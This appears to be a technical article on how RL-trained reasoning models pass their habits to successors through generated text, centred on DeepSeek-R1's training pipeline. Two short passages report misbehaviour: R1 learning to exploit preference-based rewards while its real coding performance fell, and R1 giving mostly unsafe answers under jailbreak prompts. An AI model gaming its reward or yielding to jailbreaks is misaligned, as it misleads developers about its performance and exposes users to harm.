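# Circular lineages: reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning that write training data for their successors

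## Background: how one model's text carries the effects of its training

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length, in a reasoning trace, before its answer. Developers usually make one by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The resulting traces are good training material, and developers now put many of them into the data for later models. A later model can then pick up ways of working that RL produced, even if nobody ran RL on it. The lineage becomes circular when that model writes training data for its own successor. Documented cases come from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAI.

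A model in such a lineage can inherit weights or text from an earlier model. It inherits weights, the numbers that training adjusts, when the developer takes a saved copy of the earlier model, called a checkpoint, and trains it further. It inherits text when it learns from what the earlier model wrote, and it may then start from quite different weights. Weights obviously carry the effects of training, but the reason text also carries them needs explaining.

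### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large text collection. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, explains that a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with more questions about capitals, while an assistant would answer "Paris".

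Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training (all the stages that turn a base model into a finished product). The data is more specialised than the general corpus and often includes code, mathematics, and instructions paired with answers, with general text still mixed in. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe the purpose as improving chosen abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning while keeping the general ones. Because of the instruction-and-answer text, a model labelled "base" after mid-training can already have trained on many worked answers from an earlier model.

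Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a set of example answers. It uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining, but on much less data. If another model wrote the examples, this is a form of distillation, in which the model that wrote them is the teacher and the model being trained is the student.

RL with verifiable rewards usually follows SFT. A rule or program gives a score of 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The simplest version doesn't score the reasoning that led to the answer or code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the standard example of RL on its own, was trained with RL directly from a base model, without SFT. Most models go through more stages, often including preference tuning, in which the score comes from a model of human preferences. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, the 2024 model that introduced the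 term "verifiable rewards", used about a million examples for SFT but only some 10,000 prompts for RL with such rewards. RL's share of training has grown a great deal since.

### What reinforcement learning does to a distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the effect of training is a change in those probabilities. If RL maximised reward and nothing else, the ideal result would be a model that gives only the top-scoring answer, or only the few that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

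E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the question and y a complete answer, working included. π is the model in training and π₀ the model it started as, so that π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model answers x with y. The reward is r(x,y), and E takes its average over the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero when the two agree. β sets the price of moving. The best possible π has a simple form:

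π∗(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by Z(x), its sum over all possible answers, gives the actual probabilities. Lambert gives the full derivation. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers from π, so dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. This average equals KL(π ‖ π∗) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the average is smallest when the divergence reaches its minimum of zero, which happens when π equals π∗.

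The optimum is therefore the starting model's distribution over answers, with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and the results rescaled to sum to 1. With a reward of 1 or 0, the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one rises by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another, so an oddly worded correct answer is as likely relative to a plainly worded one as it was in the starting model. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

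Real training only approximates this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero was trained with a β of 0.001 and that the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so there was no single fixed π₀. (If each 400-step stretch reached its optimum, the exponents would add up, and k stretches with penalty β would have the same effect as one with penalty β/k.) Training can also reward only the answers that the model samples, so an answer that the starting model gives once in a billion attempts will almost never be rewarded, however large the factor that the formula assigns to it.

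This is one reason many researchers think RL mostly draws out what a base model can already do. Lambert, who has promoted that view as "elicitation", now expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for the compute-intensive ones at the frontier. The copying argument that follows works either way, because where a teacher model's habits came from doesn't affect whether a student model copies them.

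### Why a student needs no reward

Suppose that RL has produced π∗, and that someone collects answers from it and fine-tunes another model on them. SFT minimises

−E[log π_student(y|x)], with y drawn from π∗

This quantity equals the entropy of π∗, which does not depend on the student, plus KL(π∗ ‖ π_student), so it is lowest when the student's distribution is the same as π∗. The reward r does not appear in the loss, but it has already determined how often each kind of answer occurs in the data. A student that matches those frequencies therefore reproduces the effect of the reward without access to it.

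*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and that training moves the student towards each token in proportion to how unlikely that token was under the student. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B to 400,000 prompts. With no RL at this stage, the student scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

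Copying has known weaknesses. The student trains on situations the teacher gets into, which are not always the ones it will get into itself. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in situations its training did not cover, and in a long trace the errors can compound. Thinking Machines also cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. This second weakness hardly limits the inheritance of habits, since style may well be the part that copies most easily.

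### The check as the source of new information

A model cannot improve by training on its own text without a filter, even if training on text from a better model helps. At temperature 1, the setting at which sampling follows the model's own probabilities, the model's answers already come from the distribution that would minimise the loss on them. Because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the weights are, the average gradient is zero and training changes nothing in expectation.

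Training on its own samples changes a model if they are drawn at a temperature other than 1, though the model learns nothing about the problems. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks one token 60% of the time over a single rival. At temperature 0.5, it picks that token 69% of the time. If the model trains on samples drawn at 0.5 until it matches them, then repeats the process, the probability rises to 84%. The model becomes more confident in the token it already favoured, whether or not that token is right. Even at temperature 1, noise can make the model somewhat worse. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own outputs, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell. They attributed this to finite batches, which push the model slightly off its starting point, so that the fixed dataset no longer matches the model being trained.

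Checking a model's answers before training on them can make the model better. The simplest way to do this is rejection sampling, in which a developer draws several answers to each prompt, keeps those that pass the check, and fine-tunes the model on them. Lambert writes that successful versions typically draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. The rule for selecting answers also affects which prompts the dataset covers. In his illustration with five prompts and four scored answers to each, taking the best answer per prompt covers all five prompts, while taking the best five answers overall yields two for one prompt and none for another. On a large scale, taking the best answers overall produces a dataset that leans towards prompts the model already answers well.

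Rejection sampling is closely related to RL. Korbak and colleagues treat a yes/no filter as a variant of the same formula, in which the factor is 1 for acceptable text and 0 for the rest. With a 0/1 reward, the RL optimum approaches this filtered distribution as β shrinks towards zero. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives the loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning as a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, applied to RL. One step weights the samples by reward and the other fits the model to the weighted samples. In practice, unlike in ordinary RL, the samples all come from the previous version of the model, so collecting data and training on it are separate jobs. This means one model can be trained on answers written by another.

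### A worked example

A hypothetical base model has two ways of answering. It answers directly 90% of the time, and 10% of those answers are correct. The other 10% of the time it checks its work first, and 60% of those answers are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 of the 900 direct ones and 60 of the 100 checked ones are correct, so its overall accuracy is 15%.

We now keep only the 150 correct answers. Checked answers were 10% of the original pile, but they are 60 of these 150, or 40%. If we fine-tune the model until it uses the two styles in those proportions, its accuracy becomes 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. Each round of filtering and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of checking by six, the ratio between the two success rates, so over three rounds the odds go from 1:9 to 2:3, then 4:1, then 24:1.

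Suppose also that the model has a habit of writing "hold on" partway through its answers. The phrase occurs in 30% of checked answers and 5% of direct ones. The checking program compares only final answers.

| Model | Answers with checking | Accuracy | Answers with the tic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 15% | 7.5% |
| After round 1 | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| After round 2 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
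| After round 3 | 96% | 58% | 29% |
| Fresh base model, fine-tuned on unfiltered answers from the round 3 model | 96% | 58% | 29% |

Although nothing rewarded the tic, it nearly quadruples because it happened to be more common in the style that training favored. Unrewarded traits have also spread in real models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

The last row shows the simplest case of inheritance through text. The fresh copy starts where the original base model did, checking one answer in ten. After one stage of SFT, in which nobody computes a reward, it has the trained model's accuracy, preference for checking and tic. If the developer removes the incorrect answers before this stage, the copy in effect goes through a fourth round and checks its work about 99% of the time.

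*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) proves that if each style of reasoning has a fixed success rate, the RL optimum weights each style's initial share by exp(success rate/β). Three rounds of filtering multiply the odds of checking by 216. A single round of RL with a β of about 0.093 would have the same effect at its optimum, since the success rates differ by 0.5 and exp(0.5/0.093) is also about 216. Under the same assumption, the paper proves for a simplified model that SFT brings a student's share of each style arbitrarily close to that style's share in the training data.

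### Where the example departs from real training

The arithmetic assumes that the model fits the proportions in its data perfectly, that accuracy within each style never changes, and that within a style the tic is unrelated to being right. The second assumption matters most. A model that matched a dataset of correct answers would always be correct, and on the training questions it might be. The example assumes that a preference for checking carries over to new questions but correctness itself does not. Accuracy can therefore never pass 60%, the success rate of the better style, because selection can only choose among the styles the model already has.

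Chen and colleagues found some support for this by comparing models before and after RL on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. They sorted the answers into patterns and measured each pattern's success rate by giving the model the opening of such an answer and letting it finish. After RL, the models used the successful patterns far more, but the success rate of a given pattern sometimes barely changed, most clearly in the number puzzles. This result is only suggestive, because Chen and colleagues themselves say "sometimes" and because another language model defined the patterns for two of the three tasks.

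*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of the whole loop. They pretrained small models on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked problems, each in a format that a search can recognise. One set, TinyGSM, gives its solutions as Python functions, another puts code between special tags, and the third uses ordinary prose. They then ran RL on grade-school word problems with a 0/1 reward. Within one pass over the problems, a model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three formats was giving nearly every answer in the TinyGSM format, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. In a model that had seen only TinyGSM, the code comments mixed single and double quote marks before RL and settled on one kind during it, though the reward did not depend on quote marks.

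In the same experiments, RL did not always favor the format that was most accurate at the start. When the researchers doubled the amount of tagged code in one pretraining mix, RL settled on tagged code even though TinyGSM answers were initially more accurate, and the final model performed worse as a result. Models with a billion parameters tended to shift to prose, in at least one case even though prose was initially the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

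Zhao and colleagues also ran the sample, filter and retrain loop almost exactly as in the worked example. They drew 64 answers per problem, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates, fine-tuned the original base model on the rest, and used the resulting model to write the next batch. Three rounds shifted the formats only modestly. In one comparison, accuracy stayed below 45%, while ordinary RL reached 60%. They suspect this is because each round restarts from the base model. Restarting would make no difference if the model fit its training data perfectly, so if they are right, the shortfall measures how imperfect the fit is. Removing duplicates may also contribute, since it removes the most answers from whichever format repeats itself most.

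The ceiling is not firm either. A billion-parameter model whose training data had worked problems in only one format, TinyGSM, still improved from 4.8% to 9.6% on a harder test, MATH-500, after RL on the easier problems. Choosing between formats cannot explain this gain, because the model had only one. The experiment does not rule out that RL was choosing among finer habits within that format.

Real training also differs in speed. Chen and colleagues show that, in their simplified model, RL converges quickly when the starting model's overall accuracy is above the success rate of every style except the best. This is always true with two styles, but with more, a mediocre but common style can delay convergence for a very long time because its success rate is also above the overall accuracy at first. SFT on good traces avoids this delay by raising the share of the best style before RL begins.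 Developers call a small set of such traces cold-start data. If an earlier RL model wrote those traces, the new model starts RL with some of the progress the earlier model made through RL.

### Inheriting weights and inheriting text

A developer who continues training from an RL checkpoint gets all of the model's behavior, including on prompts nobody has tried, and can't choose which parts to transfer. The successor generally needs the same architecture and size, and the developer needs the weights. Later training can also weaken what the successor inherits. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, on internal company documents, the model got worse at following instructions. To limit the damage, they mixed in chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written before this training. These preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

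Text from one model can be used to train models of other architectures, sizes and companies, at any stage from pretraining onwards. Developers can also filter the text before training on it. In the worked example, if the developer deletes every answer with the tic before fine-tuning the fresh copy, the copy never says "hold on", checks its work about 95% of the time instead of 96%, and scores 57% instead of 58%. The developer has to notice the tic before they can filter it out.

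On this account, text passes on only what can be read in it. That may be too simple when teacher and student started from the same weights (a shared initialisation). Some methods also fall between the two kinds of link. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, so it can pick up the teacher's habits even though the teacher generates none of the text. Developers increasingly use this method to merge several specialist models into one; Lambert counts nine teachers for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

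A model's weights are easier to trace than its training data, since every checkpoint starts either from another checkpoint or from random numbers. A developer can train a model from random numbers without RL and truthfully call it a base model, even if its pretraining corpus contains millions of reasoning traces from a model trained with RL.

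## DeepSeek-R1: rebuilt from its predecessors' text

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had first run RL on two earlier models. It then trained R1 from the base model instead of reusing either model's weights, and R1 learned to reason largely from text that the second model had written.

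DeepSeek has described this work twice. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, released with the model, was vague about the training data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) then published a fuller, peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its long supplement describes where the data came from. They call the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

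| Model | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL only |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning problems |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by Dev2 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning problems and human preferences |

All five descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, possibly including some text from reasoning models.

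### R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples. A template required the model to put its thinking process between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not specify how it should think.

The RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same question. At every step the model answered 32 questions, 16 times each. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another, equally weighted, for using the tags. GRPO then converts each reward r into an advantage:

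A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers to a question use the tags. If four are correct, those four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they get equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This becomes important when DeepSeek later tries the same method on a smaller model.

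Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took a majority vote over several attempts. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0% for the single-attempt score.)

Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Three experts drew up a list of words that signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek counted them during training. The frequency of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, so some of the late spike may come from the higher limit.

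R1-Zero was still a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single trace. Its reward depended only on the final answer and the tags, so nothing in training discouraged mixing languages. It also scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 86.1% for V3, the chat model that DeepSeek had built on the same base.

### The cold start

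The next model, Dev1, learned from cleaned-up versions of R1-Zero's traces. The first version of the paper lists using R1-Zero's output as only one of several ways DeepSeek had tried to collect such data, but the supplement gives a specific procedure centred on R1-Zero.

DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning prompts and sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero at temperature 1.0. It kept the traces with a correct final answer and a readable format. An algebra program compared the mathematical answers, and simple rules detected repetition and mixed languages. V3 then rewrote the remaining traces, with an instruction to translate the thinking into the language of the question. R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer, so V3 also wrote a short worked solution for each trace, with an instruction to add no reasoning that wasn't in the trace.

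Human annotators set the style by rewriting some traces in natural, conversational prose. DeepSeek used these before-and-after pairs as examples when prompting a model to rewrite the rest, and annotators checked the results. For programming, DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The official test cases weren't public, so an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and selected tests that exposed known incorrect solutions.

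DeepSeek did this rewriting mostly for commercial reasons, because users liked reasoning that sounded like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 tends to write "I". DeepSeek warns that this voice reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of R1's traces, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that the human-like patterns may owe a lot to data curation and SFT.

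I think the evidence from R1-Zero lets one separate two things here.

R1-Zero increasingly rechecked its work as training progressed, before any of its text was rewritten. Annotators and V3 then added the chatty first-person voice during rewriting. Models trained on R1's text pick up both traits.

Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. A few thousand traces, without RL, therefore gave V3-Base about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero got from 10,400 RL steps. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small dataset. The rewriting may also have hurt performance, and DeepSeek acknowledges that human preferences about style might limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw reasoning.

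### The 800,000 samples

DeepSeek then trained Dev1 by RL to get Dev2. It used much the same settings as for R1-Zero but added a reward for the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. It tested this reward on a smaller model trained on the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as RL went on, so cleaning the traces had evidently not been enough to prevent mixing. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, but the coding score was slightly lower.

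DeepSeek used Dev2 mainly to write training data, keeping only correct answers through rejection sampling. During RL, it had used rules to determine correctness. It now added questions that rules couldn't grade, and for some of these it had V3 judge Dev2's answers against reference answers. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 samples remained.

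The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself, and some software engineering. DeepSeek took some of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For some tasks, it also had V3, a chat model, write out a train of thought before answering, and R1 learned from that text too. DeepSeek told V3 to write these thoughts in short conversational paragraphs that start from who the user is and what they need.

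| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. General samples make up 22% of the dataset by count but only 6% by length, because the mathematical and coding traces are much longer. The dataset totals about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number used to pretrain V3-Base.

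These filters could let through many habits that nobody had asked for. Marjanović and colleagues examined 400 of R1's traces and found that it often returns to assumptions it has already checked, which they call rumination. When asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue and half as many white, R1 reaches three almost at once, then repeatedly rechecks the meaning of "half that much". A check on the final answer would accept this trace as readily as a shorter one. The researchers can't tell whether the habit began in RL or in the curated data, since they looked only at the finished model.

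### Back to the base weights

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these samples instead of training Dev2 further, so Dev2 contributed text but no weights.

The supplement to the *Nature* article lists V3-Base as the starting point for both rounds of SFT, and the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also describes retraining V3-Base on the new data. The article itself mentions only another round of SFT, which could be taken to mean that training continued from Dev2, but Marjanović and colleagues also write that this stage "starts anew". *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a general technique in which developers use an RL-trained model only to collect data for the original checkpoint. Neither of these last two papers is independent evidence of what DeepSeek did, but any other reading is hard to support.

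R1 inherited none of R1-Zero's weights, although R1-Zero took 69% of the reported GPU hours. DeepSeek puts R1-Zero at 101,000 GPU hours, the SFT data at 5,000, and R1's own training at 41,000. These figures leave out V3-Base's pretraining.

Starting over may have been worthwhile because DeepSeek could filter Dev2's text but not its weights. A simple rule was enough to delete traces that mixed languages.

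Guo and colleagues tested every checkpoint, which makes it possible to see how much survived the restart:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
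| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev3 is the one to look at, because its weights had never been through RL. On AIME 2024 it ties with R1-Zero, which started from the same base and got there by RL alone. (The test has only 30 problems, so a gap of 0.2 points means nothing.)

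Dev3's improvement over Dev1, as a percentage of Dev2's, gives a rough measure of how much of the first RL stage's gain the text passed on. It is 127% on AIME, 121% on CNMO, 118% on LiveCodeBench and 111% on GPQA, but only 68% on factual recall. It is 71% on MATH-500, though the whole RL gain there was only 1.7 points.

Dev3 can outperform Dev2, whose samples it was trained on, because DeepSeek first discarded the incorrect samples, which amounts to another round of selection. Dev3 also learned from V3's data, which Dev2 had no part in writing. DeepSeek's table has no model trained on Dev2's samples alone, so the two contributions can't be separated. SFT did pass on more than the ability to solve easy problems. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, Dev1 solved 23%, Dev2 30% and Dev3 33%.

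R1-Zero still has the best scores on CNMO and GPQA, and both leads are statistically significant. Performance dropped with the cold start, and later training recovered only part of the loss. One reason may be that R1-Zero finished training with a limit of 65,536 tokens, while the first RL stage and both rounds of SFT had a limit of 32,768, so its longest reasoning could not have been included in the data.

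DeepSeek then turned Dev3 into R1 with 1,700 more steps of RL. It used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when trained on them for longer. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. R1 scored 25 points higher than Dev3 on AlpacaEval. Guo and colleagues call the gains in mathematics and code marginal. That fits the AIME result, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283, nearly twice as much as in the first RL stage. Some of R1's skill at programming contests therefore came from RL on its own weights.

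### What V3 did for R1

V3 never learned by imitation from R1-Zero in this pipeline, yet it had a hand in almost every stage of R1's training:

- It rewrote R1-Zero's traces for the cold start and wrote the summaries that went with them.
- It wrote short traces for trivial sums such as 1 + 2, so that the model would not deliberate over them at length.
- It judged some of Dev2's answers against reference answers.
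- It supplied part of its own SFT data, and wrote trains of thought for some tasks outside mathematics and code.
- It compared pairs of answers to train the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek asked it about each pair four times, shuffling the order, and kept 66,000 pairs on which its averaged preference was clear.

The last of these let R1 inherit from V3 without sharing weights or copying text. DeepSeek trained a reward model on V3's preference judgments, then used the reward model's scores to train R1. If V3's judgments favored certain phrasings, R1 could have picked them up this way without training on anything V3 wrote. DeepSeek guarded against one such bias by making the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. V3 had itself learned from an earlier, internal R1 model, so some of what it passed on may have originated in RL.

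V3's caution, however, did not carry over well. On DeepSeek's own safety test, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, against 17.6% of V3's. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the shares rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. Marjanović and colleagues also found R1 more prone to harmful answers than V3. R1 shares V3's base model and some of its data, but it was not built from V3's finished weights, and long reasoning may create additional weaknesses. In DeepSeek's online service, V3 also reviews conversations that contain risky keywords. With that system switched on, R1's unsafe share under jailbreaks falls to 4.3%, mostly because the service refuses to answer.

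### The small students

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 samples, without any RL, and released them as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill". The name is a little misleading. Dev2 wrote the reasoning samples, before the final R1 existed. R1 is closer to an older sibling of these models than to their teacher, since Dev3 learned from the same dataset. That means Dev3 can go in the same table:

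| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (Dev3) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

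Training on the text worked for models from different companies and with different architectures, including models hundreds of times smaller than V3-Base. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the larger Llama student, which had 70 billion. The smallest student scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% against 9.3%), but well below it on graduate-level science and programming. Traces can teach a small model how to work through a competition problem without giving it the knowledge of a large model.

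DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well through its own RL. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or over five million answers in total. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the student trained on 800,000 answers it had not generated itself. The student also scored higher on LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%), GPQA (62.1% to 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% to 91.6%).

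This may be because GRPO gives a model no signal from a question it fails 16 times out of 16, whereas a worked solution always gives it something to copy. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* argues more generally that a model must already have some chance of success for RL to work. DeepSeek had run into this problem early in the project, when RL failed to improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model. Their answers got longer but also more repetitive.

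However, DeepSeek tested only one RL recipe on one model, and the student learned from a teacher some 20 times its size that had already been trained with RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares versions of the same Qwen2.5-32B and finds that one trained with DAPO, a later RL method, averages 93.6% on three mathematics tests and beats the distilled version. Those tests are easier than AIME, so the result weakens DeepSeek's conclusion without overturning it. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek found that applying RL to the distilled students improved them significantly, though it released only the versions without the added RL.

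## DeepSeek-V3: a chat model taught by an internal R1

DeepSeek released V3, the chat model that rewrote traces and judged answers for R1, in December 2024, about four weeks before R1. Both start from V3-Base, but V3 answers without writing a long trace first. Some of its skill in mathematics and programming still comes from a reasoning model. DeepSeek reports in V3's technical report that it used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to produce the reasoning part of V3's fine-tuning data.

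DeepSeek used intermediate models, which it calls expert models, to write V3's training data instead of fine-tuning V3 directly on the internal R1's answers. Each expert was trained for one domain, such as mathematics, code or general reasoning. The internal R1's answers were accurate, but DeepSeek complains of overthinking, poor formatting and excessive length, and fine-tuning on them directly would have taught V3 those faults too.

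### How the experts learned two styles

An expert's training begins with SFT on two samples for each problem:

- the problem with its original answer, which is short and conventionally formatted
- a system prompt, the problem, and the internal R1's answer

A system prompt is a block of instructions placed ahead of the user's message. This one tells the model to reflect on its work and verify it.

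The system prompt lets the expert learn two separate distributions, a short style for the problem alone and the R1 style for the problem with the prompt. If the training samples had no system prompt, the same problem would appear with a short answer in one sample and a long one in the other, and the expert could at best learn to produce each style half the time. Both styles are learned in the same weights, so the R1 style probably remains possible, though uncommon, when the prompt is absent.

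DeepSeek then trains the expert with RL, sampling its answers at a high temperature. The answers start to combine patterns from both sources even without a system prompt. DeepSeek reports that after hundreds of RL steps the expert has learned to use the R1 patterns and performs better overall.

DeepSeek doesn't explain why the high temperature helps, but a likely reason is that RL can only reward what the model samples. Suppose that without the prompt an expert double-checks its result 2% of the time at temperature 1, and that this comes down to one choice between two tokens. Among 16 answers to a problem, the chance that at least one includes a double-check is 28%. At temperature 1.5 the expert double-checks 7% of the time, and the chance rises to 68%. If that answer is the only correct one of the 16, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, a strong push towards double-checking. (These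 numbers are invented. DeepSeek gives neither the temperature nor the group size for the experts, and names GRPO only for V3's own RL.)

The reason the answers stayed short is less clear. RL had made R1-Zero's answers much longer, and DeepSeek mentions no length penalty for the experts. Their answers may have stayed short because the experts began RL with a short default style, learned from the original answers, and trained for only hundreds of steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. The later selection among their answers may also have favored short ones.

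### From the experts to V3

Once an expert had finished RL, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect its good answers, which became the reasoning part of V3's SFT data. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. The full set has 1.5 million examples, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many came from the experts. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the full set for two epochs, or passes through the data.

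V3 is two copying steps away from the internal R1. The experts imitated R1's answers and then changed through further training with RL, and V3 imitated the experts. In the cold start for R1, V3 rewrote existing traces and could change the wording while keeping the steps. The experts instead solved the problems themselves, so they passed on a way of working they had learned from R1 rather than edited copies of its solutions.

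The arrangement also moves the compute for RL away from the student. DeepSeek attributes about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours to post-training. R1-Zero's RL later took 101,000 GPU hours. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it almost certainly leaves out the training of the internal R1, and perhaps the experts' training too.

DeepSeek doesn't say which model the experts started from, what reward they were trained on, or how it chose among their correct answers. These details would help in tracing what V3 inherited. The starting model matters because, if it was V3-Base, the experts and V3 shared an initialisation, which may let the experts pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

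### The experiment on DeepSeek-V2.5

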